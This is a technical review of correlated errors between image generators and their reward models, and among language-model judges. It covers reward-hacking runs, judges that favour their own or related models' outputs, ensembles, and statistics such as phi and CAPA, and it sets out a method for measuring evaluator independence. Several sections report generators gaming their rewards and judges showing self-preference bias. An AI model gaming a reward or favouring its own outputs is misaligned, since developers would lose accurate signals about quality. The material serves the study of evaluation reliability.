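Both judges put the generator trained on DiT-Reward ahead overall at every checkpoint. Its lead came from visual quality, realism and detail, where it scored 0.38 to 0.49 points higher with GPT-5 and 0.62 to 0.69 higher with Gemini-3-Flash. The generator trained on HPSv3 scored 0.09 and 0.10 points higher on how well the images matched their prompts, mainly because it was ahead late in training. A shared blind spot would show up on this measure, but the gap is small, and the measure combines number with objects, attributes and setting.

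Visible reward hacking appeared in both runs at around step 1,020. Faces and objects became rigid and front-facing, and the images drifted from their prompts. The HPSv3 run tended towards excessive colour and contrast, while the DiT-Reward run had muted colours and added faces that were not in the prompts. Sharing weights with the generator does not seem to have made DiT-Reward much quicker to exploit than HPSv3, though one run per reward is weak evidence.

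The comparison cannot isolate the effect of shared pretraining, because the two reward models also differ in other ways. HPSv3 started from Qwen2-VL, which was trained to answer questions about images, while DiT-Reward started from a network trained to generate them. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on questions is better for following text and training on generation is better for judging structure. DiT-Reward also uses only the vectors for image positions, and they propose adding the text vectors. Either difference could explain the weaker match with prompts, even if the generator and DiT-Reward had not shared pretraining.

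There is still some reason to suspect that DiT-Reward inherited a weakness with position. The SpatialReward results suggested that the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium probably made little use of the position information in its text vectors. If the Large version has the same fault, DiT-Reward started with it, and preference training may not have removed it. Matched foils about position would test this directly.

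One could separate the effect of shared pretraining from that of backbone type by building a reward model from each of two generators, then training each generator separately with each reward model. If sharing is harmful, each generator should do worse with the reward model built from it than the overall quality of the two reward models would predict.

### Encoders that favour their own generator

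*SelfEval* (Rambhatla and Misra, 2023) reports a crossed comparison like this, but with CLIP scores instead of training. It compares two versions of a latent diffusion model (the type to which Stable Diffusion belongs), one with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 and the other with that of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. On all three sets of prompts, the first version scored higher when the images were scored with CLIP ViT-L/14, and the second scored higher when they were scored with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14.

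A difference in overall quality between the generators cannot explain the reversal. Rambhatla and Misra suspect that images keep some trace of the text encoder used to generate them, and that the same CLIP model scores them higher as a result. The reversal is fairly direct evidence that a shared encoder can raise a generator's score. But with only two generators and two encoders, the encoders might give weight to different qualities, and each generator might happen to be strong in those its own encoder scores highly. A higher score also doesn't show that the evaluator misses more of that generator's errors.

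As a remedy, SelfEval uses the generator as its own evaluator. It takes a real image x with its correct caption and several wrong ones. It adds noise to the image in 100 steps and computes the probability the generator assigns to each step back towards the original, given a caption c. It then multiplies these probabilities and combines the results for ten noise samples to estimate p(x | c). SelfEval picks the caption with the highest estimate, and the generator's score is the share of images for which this caption is correct.

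Using the generator in this way does not hide its errors, because people supplied the captions. If the text encoder gives "four apples" and "five apples" the same vector, then p(x | c) is the same for both captions, whatever the image, and SelfEval's accuracy at choosing between them is at chance. If SelfEval scored the generator's own images instead, it could hide the generator's errors. A generator that usually draws four apples for "five apples" gives such images a high probability under that prompt, so SelfEval would score them highly.

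Rambhatla and Misra tested SelfEval on four generators, two with CLIP text encoders and two with T5. For each type of generator, they checked whether SelfEval and human raters preferred the same encoder on five skills. SelfEval agreed with the raters in eight of the ten comparisons. CLIPScore also agreed with them in eight, and one of its two disagreements was on counting.

SelfEval's accuracy on counting was 22.8% to 26.3%, where chance is 25%, while CLIP ViT-L/14 reached 67.8%. For one pair of generators, human raters preferred the T5 version's images on counting prompts by 140 votes to 11, but the two SelfEval scores differed by only 1.9 points. SelfEval avoids the bias of an outside evaluator, but its estimates seem too weak to be much use for judging how well a generator counts.

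### Refitting the reward as the generator changes

In DiT-Reward, the reward model stays fixed while the generator learns. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the reward along with the generator, a video model called Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B. A small network, the reward head, computes a score from the features in one of the generator's layers.

With a fixed head, training failed quickly. The reward rose to about 0.95 within about 20 updates, while the videos blurred by step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Adding a loss that kept the generator close to real videos slowed the decline but did not stop it. Over 1,000 steps of one such run, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, the rating for image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2, and the share of videos with noticeable motion fell from 68% to 28%. Another table in the paper lists image quality at 60.0 after 500 steps with a fixed reward, so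 the size of the decline is uncertain.

Su, Han and colleagues attribute the failure to the generator moving away from the videos on which the reward head was trained. Their method, CoRe, therefore refits the head ten times before each update of the generator, using the generator's latest videos. If ℓ is the head's score, the loss is

softplus(ℓ(generated) − ℓ(good)) + 0.5 × softplus(ℓ(poor) − ℓ(good))

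where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), and "good" and "poor" are real videos that people preferred or rejected. The second term gives the head a reason to judge quality, since both of its videos are real. The generator, in turn, gets no further push from the score once its video scores as high as a matching real one.

Training with CoRe for 600 steps raised the average of six quality ratings from 81.4 to 84.1. All of that gain came from motion, which rose from 68.1 to 86.7, while the average of the other five ratings fell slightly, from 84.1 to 83.5. With refitting alone, without the matched target or a second term that kept the generator's features close to those of real videos, motion first increased and then fell below 20%.

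These experiments include no comparison with a reward built on a different network, so they can't show how much the shared features contributed. Su, Han and colleagues argue that sharing makes exploitation easier because the reward's gradient passes through the same features that the reward uses. The failure they describe also differs from a shared misinterpretation of the prompt. Refitting the reward head helps when the features differ between good and bad videos and the head has learned the wrong response to them. If the features were the same for four apples and five, refitting the head would not help.

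### A theorem in favour of sharing

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, argue that a shared backbone leaves less room for reward hacking. Their system translates planning tasks from ordinary language into a formal language for a solver. A single language model serves as the Actor, which writes the translation, the Judge, which predicts whether the solver will succeed, and the Editor, which repairs failures. The three roles share about 95% of their parameters, and the rest are specific to each role.

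Let J be the Actor's expected reward and C the expected correctness of its output. Zhang, Mao and colleagues define the direction of reward hacking as

g = ∇J − a∇C

where a is a positive constant. A small change Δ in the parameters then produces a gain of g · Δ that correctness does not explain. If Δ has length at most 1, the largest possible gain is the length of g. They assume that g is random and equally likely to point in any direction, with standard deviation σ in each dimension. Its expected length in d dimensions is then roughly σ√d.

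If the Actor is a separate model with P parameters, d is P. For the shared model, the theorem covers only changes that leave the Judge and the Editor unaffected, and it assumes that every direction in the backbone affects at least one of them. Only the Actor's own h parameters can then change, so the largest gain is at most about σ√h. Each role's own part is about 1.67% of the model, so this bound is roughly an eighth of the bound for a separate Actor the size of the whole shared model. If k directions in the backbone affected neither the Judge nor the Editor, the bound would be about σ√(h + k).

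The result depends heavily on excluding changes that affect the Judge. In actual training, all three roles update the backbone together, so one update can change both the Actor and the Judge. The conditions also don't fit DiT-Reward, whose weights stay fixed while the generator's change, or CoRe, whose reward loss trains only the head and does not constrain the backbone.

More importantly, limiting how a model can change does not remove an error it already has. Suppose the shared backbone treats "four apples" and "five apples" alike before training starts. The Actor can then make a mistake and the Judge can approve it without any change in the parameters, but the theorem bounds only the gain from such changes. It also excludes changes that might repair the error, because correcting the backbone would also affect the Judge or the Editor.

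In the planning experiments, the shared model succeeded on 71% of tasks in one set, and three separate models succeeded on none. This doesn't show that the shared model hacked less, because success meant satisfying the solver, and a system that had learned to exploit the solver would also have scored well. The separate models apparently failed to learn the task at all. The solver also gives the Judge a check from outside the model, which image generators and their reward models usually lack.

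### Reward models that share a pretraining run

The cleanest experiment on shared pretraining used language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human preferences. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task, in which some pairs shared a pretraining run and others did not. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

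Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model at a time for best-of-n selection and scored the selected text with the others. The table gives average scores for the largest models, which have 3 billion parameters.

| Task | Score from the selecting model | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Helpful replies, best of 32 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

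For summaries, the selecting model rated its choices 0.53 higher than models from other pretraining runs did. Models from the same run rated them 0.28 higher, about half of that excess. The share was about 41% for helpful replies, and up to 73% for smaller models. An evaluator that shares pretraining with the reward model will therefore tend to repeat some of its mistakes. This matters when someone trains an image generator with HPSv2 and checks it with PickScore, since both started from the same OpenCLIP weights.

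Eisenstein and colleagues also tested ensembles, which average the scores of five reward models. A separate, larger reward model scored the selected summaries above ordinary output from the same generator 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with five from one pretraining run, and 90.0% with five from different runs. For helpful replies, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. In evaluations by PaLM 2, a language model not trained on these preferences, using different runs also gave better summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on replies.

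Combining reward models from different pretraining runs did not prevent reward hacking. After reinforcement learning on an ensemble of five reward models, about half of the helpful replies contained lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case the ensemble members had the same bias, although they shared no pretrained weights. They did share the type of network, the source of pretraining text and the fine-tuning data.

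The reason is easy to see if member i gives the score

rᵢ = r* + b + eᵢ

where r* is the true quality, b an error common to all members and eᵢ an independent error. Averaging more members shrinks the contribution of eᵢ towards zero but leaves b as it was. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for training. As the ensemble grows, the trained model converges to the one that the members' average reward favours, even if that average is biased.

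Other work varies how much the ensemble members share. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward heads on one frozen language model. If that model gives two texts the same features, each head must give them the same score, so disagreement among the heads cannot reveal that the model missed a difference between the texts. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members each had a slightly modified backbone resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in their heads.

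Using evaluators from different model families doesn't guarantee success either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on mathematics, with a reward averaged over four evaluators. One was the model being trained, and the other three came from different families and stayed fixed. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

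### Judges that favour their own captions

Vision-language models can also favour their own output when they act as judges. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 of these models caption 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions. Because a model could score its own captions highly just because they are good, Koyama and colleagues put all the judges' scores on a common scale, then compared the scores that each captioner received from different judges. A positive result means that a judge rated a captioner more highly than the judges did on average.

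All 12 models favoured their own captions, whether or not they also saw captions written by people. When they had human captions for reference, this preference ranged from 0.49 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described stacked wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the image. Most judges gave this caption a below-average score, but Gemini gave it full marks.

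Related models also tended to favour each other. Four of the 12 models use language models from the Qwen family, and 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive. Of the 495 possible groups of four, at most one had more positive scores. Two of the four Qwen-based models use versions of the same image encoder, SigLIP, but that pair accounts for only 2 of the 12 scores, so a shared image encoder cannot explain most of the pattern. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, one of which has a different image encoder and a different language model but was trained partly on data the LLaVA project generated. Koyama and colleagues could not determine the cause of these preferences, since models in a family often share components as well as training data.

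A judge could favour its own captions for at least two reasons. It might misread the image the same way when captioning and when judging, as Gemini may have done with the beehives. Or it might give high scores to wording it finds probable, as earlier studies of language models found. Only the first would carry over directly to judging generated images, where the judge did not write the prompt. In the GenEval 2 results, Qwen3-VL did not seem to favour images from Qwen-Image.

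Combining judges reduced the bias. An ensemble of five models, with weights fitted to human ratings, scored 0.15 on the same measure, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone, and agreed with people about as well. But this measure compares judges with one another, so it would show no bias if all 12 models overrated the same kind of wrong caption.

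## Correlated errors measured among language-model judges

In nearly all the studies in this section, the judges are language models that assess text, such as claims, answers or pairs of replies, and not images, so the numbers may not carry over to image evaluators. But researchers have developed the statistics of shared errors further for text than for images. They have also tested the common advice to choose a judge from a different model family, such as Llama instead of Qwen.

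### Overlap beyond chance

Two accurate models get most of the same items right even if nothing connects them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, devised a measure called error consistency to correct for this. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong should be

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

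This is 82% for two models that are each 90% accurate, and 50% for two that are each 50% accurate. If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is Cohen's kappa for the two models' right-or-wrong records:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

It is 0 if the two models' errors are independent.

Error consistency is closely related to the error correlation phi. In terms of the covariance of the two models' errors, it equals

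κ = 2 Cov / [ p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) ]

κ and phi are identical if the models are equally accurate; otherwise κ is somewhat closer to zero. For a generator that fails on 30% of prompts and an evaluator that is blind on 20%, the highest possible phi is 0.76 and the highest possible κ is 0.74.

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet. On a set of line drawings, the two networks with the highest error consistency (0.793) had different architectures. Networks trained on the same data can evidently make similar errors even when their designs differ.

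Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers differ, and it ignores how confident each model is. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for both with CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which they designed for multiple-choice questions. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The observed agreement is the average over all questions of

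Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

which is how often the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance is

p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

where p̄ is a model's average probability for the correct option and n is the number of options. The last factor assumes that a model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then combines observed and expected agreement in the same way as κ.

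In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two questions with two options each. One model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only for the first question. Both models therefore get the first question right and the second wrong, so their error consistency is 1, but their CAPA is 0.21.

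Part of that difference reflects the models' uncertainty. A model that always splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 and is right half the time has a CAPA of only 0.04 with an exact copy of itself. Two models can therefore have a low CAPA because they are unsure, even if they make the same mistakes. For pass-or-fail verdicts without probabilities, CAPA equals error consistency, because a verdict can be wrong in only one way.

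### How similarity affects a judge's scores

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. They separately used CAPA to measure how similar each model was to each judge, based on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The correlation between the scores a judge gave and the models' similarity to that judge averaged 0.84 across the nine judges.

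Accuracy explains part of this, because a model that answers well will resemble a good judge and also deserve high marks. With the models' accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity to the judge and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple choice (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues do not claim that similarity causes the higher scores. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

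Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. The judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The reason is that the judge's error in estimating a model's accuracy is

P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

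Suppose the judge answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and the model answers 60% correctly. If their errors were unrelated, the judge would underrate the model by about 9 points, because it would mark many correct answers wrong and seldom give the same wrong answer as the model. If instead the model errs on every question the judge gets wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge overrates the model by 12 points. If the two swapped roles in this second case, the weaker model would underrate the stronger one by 8 points.

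Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of four-option questions, pairs of language models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. They would have agreed 33% of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random.

### How many independent votes a panel has

A panel of judges loses much of its value if the judges make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

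The mean phi over all pairs of judges was 0.391. To convert this into a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. For k judges,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's errors have variance v, the average error of k judges has variance

(v/k) × [1 + (k − 1) × mean phi]

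which is the same as for n_eff independent judges. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1 / (mean phi), so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

This number describes how much noise averaging removes, not how often the majority is right. Because the judges' errors are correlated, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

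Judges may also fail together because some items are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty, according to how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's right-or-wrong record separately within each level. Shuffling preserves each judge's error rate at each level but breaks any other link between the judges. Over 10,000 shuffles, the mean phi averaged 0.060 and never reached 0.391.

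In a second test, Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same error rates as the real ones. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real majority. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of this gap to shared difficulty when using three difficulty levels, or 13.5% when using ten.

These tests measure difficulty only by human disagreement, so an item that people find easy and every language model finds hard would not count as difficult. The correct answer is also less certain where people disagree, and 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong were in the third of items where people disagreed most. But doubtful answers cannot explain most of the result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

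The panel did little better than its best member (72.0% against 71.8%), and on three other datasets the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But finding the best judge requires the correct answers, so a panel can still be a sensible choice when they aren't available. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations for labelling shop products was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge.

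### Choosing a judge from another family

Kohli's results suggest that using judges from different model families does little to make their errors independent. The two same-family pairs had a phi of about 0.44, and the other pairs averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. Two same-family pairs are too few to settle the question, and *SynthAVE* reports a larger difference, with a mean correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. However, some of its configurations seem to differ only in the prompt, which would raise the within-family correlation.

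Kim, Garg and colleagues compared far more models. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. Even models from different developers can make very similar errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have announced no connection.

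Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing judges from different model families reduces the errors that both miss. They had 15 models from five families assess claims from five datasets. They mostly used probes, which are linear classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe uses logistic regression. False agreement is the share of false claims that both judges accept.

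| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both types of probe, but false agreement was slightly higher with logistic probes. This was partly because two families had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families. With mass-mean probes, it was still lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), but this difference was no longer clear when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size.

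The effect is small because false agreement depends on error rates as well as on phi, as in the formula for undetected failures. Suppose two judges each accept 22% of false claims and phi is 0.36. The two then wrongly agree on about 11.0% of false claims. Lowering phi by 0.07, about the reduction for mass-mean probes without the two single-model families, would reduce this by 1.2 percentage points. Lowering both error rates to 18% and leaving phi at 0.36 would reduce it by about 2.5 points.

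False agreement also varied around the average, from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair. Measuring a particular pair is therefore much more informative than checking whether the two models come from the same family.

A fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found a similar pattern. A Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. The experiment also tested systems in which some models propose a verdict and another audits it. The system whose errors were least consistent with those of the judge it replaced (κ = 0.34) improved accuracy by 10.0 points, while the one with the most consistent errors (κ = 0.65) improved it by 3.0. There were only six such systems, but independence seems to have helped when it was measured directly. The difference came from combining a model that was reluctant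 to commit to a verdict with a more decisive one, not from mixing families.

### When accuracy matters more than independence

More accurate judges often have more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels on two datasets where a judge chooses the better of two replies. The accuracy, phi and number of votes in the table are for the first dataset, RewardBench.

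| Panel | Mean accuracy | Mean phi | Independent votes | Majority accuracy, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Five open-weight and six frontier models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the panel with the fewest independent votes had the most accurate majority. Its judges made few errors, even though they shared many of them. Two judges that are each 92% accurate and whose errors correlate at phi = 0.56 are both wrong on about 5% of items, compared with about 16% for two judges that are each 66% accurate and whose errors correlate at phi = 0.20.

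On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the three strong models averaged only 71% accuracy, the mixed panel did best. Independence may therefore help more when the available judges are about equally good. But the first comparison used only 400 pairs of replies and the second only 300, so the small differences between the mixed panel and the three strong models could be due to chance.

Goel and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and similarity among 130 models. They grouped models of similar accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Error consistency, which ignores probabilities, showed the same trend, so greater confidence cannot be the whole explanation.

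Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of the pattern. Suppose 3% of the answers in a two-choice test are wrong, and two judges make independent errors on 5% of items. Each judge scores about 92%. Where the key is wrong, both judges are usually right but marked wrong, so phi is about 0.33 even though their real errors are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by randomly reversing up to 10% of the answers, which raised phi only from 0.208 to 0.226. But their open-weight judges averaged 63% accuracy, and a faulty answer key raises phi far more when judges make few errors of their own.

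Some evidence suggests that faulty reference answers are not the main cause of the correlated errors. Such answers should be most common among the questions that the most models get wrong, but Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on those questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, but could not separate the effects of shared training from those of human raters' unstated conventions.

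Agreement between models can be more informative when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had a panel of models from four families solve problems instead of judging other models' solutions. One model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each of 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Choosing the answer that the panel agreed on solved 56.7% of the problems, the best result possible with those candidates. Choosing the most common of the 12 answers solved 36.7%, and using the model's scores of its own solutions solved 30.0%.

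Two judges that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer, but a competition problem has many possible wrong answers, so unrelated mistakes seldom form a majority. Asking several judges how many apples an image shows may therefore work better than asking whether it shows five. Judges can still share misconceptions. On a set of graduate science questions, all the models in Liu's panel gave the same wrong answer 3.0% of the time.

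### A lower bound without correct answers

Most of these measurements require the correct answers, which developers often lack for the material they want to check. Gorbett and colleagues devised a lower bound on false agreement that does not require them. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and have each judge assess both claims separately. If two judges each accept both claims in a pair, they have both accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore the minimum rate of false agreement.

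For example, two judges might assess 100 pairs of claims about numbers, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both judges accept the false claim in ten pairs, and both also accept the true one in six of those, false agreement is 10% and the lower bound is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one judge accepts only the false claim. That judge is wrong but consistent, so its answers look like those of a judge that is right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone cannot give a higher bound without further assumptions.

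The share of false agreement that the bound detects varies widely. For the models' ordinary text answers, it was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset. But the models tended to say yes too often, which makes contradictions more common. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the range was 30% to 78%. They trained most of the probes on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers. On RTE, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the median false agreement for mass-mean probes was 12.3%, while the median bound was 1.4%.

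A low bound is therefore no evidence that two judges seldom share errors. The method also requires each pair to have exactly one true claim. If both claims are true, a judge that accepts them both is right, and the bound is too high. Even when every pair meets this requirement, the method can detect two judges that ignore a distinction and accept every claim, but not two that consistently mistake left for right.

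## How to measure an evaluator's independence from a generator

To measure an evaluator's independence, a developer has to test it and the generator on the same prompts, then count the prompts on which both fail. Numbers below without a named source are illustrative.

### Listing what the two systems share

The developer can start by listing both systems' text encoders, image encoders, original pretrained weights and known training data. The list should also include any model that filtered the generator's training data or scored its images.

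Some papers on image quality already track whether a metric and a generator rely on the same encoder. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) uses one metric based on CLIP ViT-L/14 and another based on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. SeFi-Image, one of the generators it tests, works in a space built on DINOv2 features, so the paper calls the CLIP metric "the more independent of the two" for that generator.

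A metric can be misleading when it uses the same encoder that the generator was trained to match. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) trained generators to match the features of different networks, including a copy of Inception, the network that FID normally uses. On all but one of the measures computed with CLIP or DINOv2 instead, the generator trained on Inception features did worse than those trained on other pretrained features. These measures assess how realistic and varied the images are, not whether they match a prompt.

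Measuring how many errors two systems share requires a test. A list of their components can't show this, and it will leave out any overlap that companies haven't disclosed.

### Prompts and matched images

The test needs prompts for each skill, such as counting, position and negation, plus ordinary prompts for comparison. Each prompt needs a matched foil, such as "exactly four cats" for "exactly three cats". The generator makes images from both, and people record what each image shows without knowing which prompt produced it.

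These labels show where the generator failed and supply images for testing the evaluator. An image that people agree has four cats is correct for one prompt and wrong for the other. If the generator never draws exactly four cats, the developer can use an edited image or one from another generator. However, the correct and wrong images should come from the same source where possible, so that the evaluator can't choose between them by style.

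An evaluator's miss rate also depends on which generator made the errors, so its rate on one generator's errors is a poor guide to its rate on another's. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven language-model judges on flawed answers to the same questions from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges' accuracy was 17.8 points lower on average with Claude's errors, although an automatic check had rated the two sets of errors about equally subtle. The ranking of the judges changed much less.

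One image per prompt is a noisy measure of the generator. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, bias scores from one random seed correlated at only 0.62 with scores from another, while scores averaged over three seeds had a reliability of 0.83. A developer could generate three or five images per prompt and count the prompt as a failure if most of them are wrong.

The evaluator also needs more than one comparison per prompt, because a guess on a single pair of images is right half the time. Suppose the generator fails on 40% of prompts, the evaluator is blind on 30% and guesses on those, and the true phi is 0.45. With one pair per prompt, the test would record evaluator failures on only 15% of prompts, and the measured phi would be about 0.29.

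NaturalBench, a test of vision-language models, has a format that reduces this problem. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes each item as two similar images and two questions, where the answer to each question differs between the images. An evaluator that guesses yes or no at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four answers right. For an evaluator that gives scores instead of verdicts, four pairs of correct and wrong images for one prompt give the same protection against guessing.

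### A worked example with 200 prompts

Suppose that, out of 200 prompts, the generator fails on 80 and the evaluator fails to reliably distinguish correct images from wrong ones on 60.

| | Evaluator fails | Evaluator succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator fails | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| Generator succeeds | 16 | 104 | 120 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

If the failures were unrelated, both systems would fail on about 80 × 60 / 200 = 24 prompts. They actually both fail on 44, so

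phi = (0.22 − 0.12) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.45

The evaluator fails on 55% of the prompts that the generator gets wrong, but on only 13% of those it gets right.

A developer can estimate a 95% confidence interval for phi by drawing 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculating phi. After the developer does this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw has to keep all the images for a prompt together, because images from the same prompt are not independent. In this example, the interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.57. Narrowing it to 0.05 on either side would take about 1,300 prompts.

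The developer should also check how many of the generator's actual wrong images the evaluator accepts. If it accepts far fewer than 55% of the images from those 80 prompts, the matched images were probably harder than the generator's ordinary mistakes.

### Phi when one model does both jobs

Some published results allow a similar calculation for a single model that both interprets and generates images. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave such models questions they could answer in words or with an image. For one kind of question, the model saw two types of object and had to swap their quantities. Phi is the same whether calculated from correct answers or from failures.

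On these number questions, Show-o2 was right 16.2% of the time when it answered in words, 15.2% when it answered with an image, and 7.0% both ways, so phi is about 0.35. For Bagel, the figures were 17.0%, 8.4% and 2.4%, so phi is only about 0.09. These phi values are rough because so few answers were right both ways, but they suggest that even a single model that answers in words and generates images need not make the same errors in both.

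Raw agreement is a less reliable measure of independence. Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026) compared generation and understanding fact by fact in a test called XTC-Bench. One model, MMaDA-8B, had the third-highest agreement between the two tasks, 0.63, although it scored only 0.27 for generation and 0.38 for understanding. The researchers attribute this to correlated wrong answers. But two unrelated tasks with those scores would have an agreement of at least about 0.56, so chance could explain most of the agreement.

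### Separating shared errors from shared difficulty

In the worked example, suppose that half of the 200 prompts are about counting.

| Prompts | Generator fails | Evaluator fails | Both fail | Expected by chance | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 counting | 65 | 52 | 40 | 33.8 | 0.26 |
| 100 ordinary | 15 | 8 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| All 200 | 80 | 60 | 44 | 24 | 0.45 |

Phi is lower within each group than overall because both systems fail more often on counting prompts. Across all 200 prompts, the two systems share 44 failures, 20 more than expected by chance. Using each group's own failure rates raises the expected number to 35, so the difference between counting and ordinary prompts accounts for 11 of the 20. The other nine are unexplained. If the developer shuffled the evaluator's results within each group, 44 or more joint failures would occur less than once in 1,000 shuffles.

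The separate phi values are much less certain than the overall one. The interval for counting runs from about 0.07 to 0.45, and the value for ordinary prompts depends on just four joint failures.

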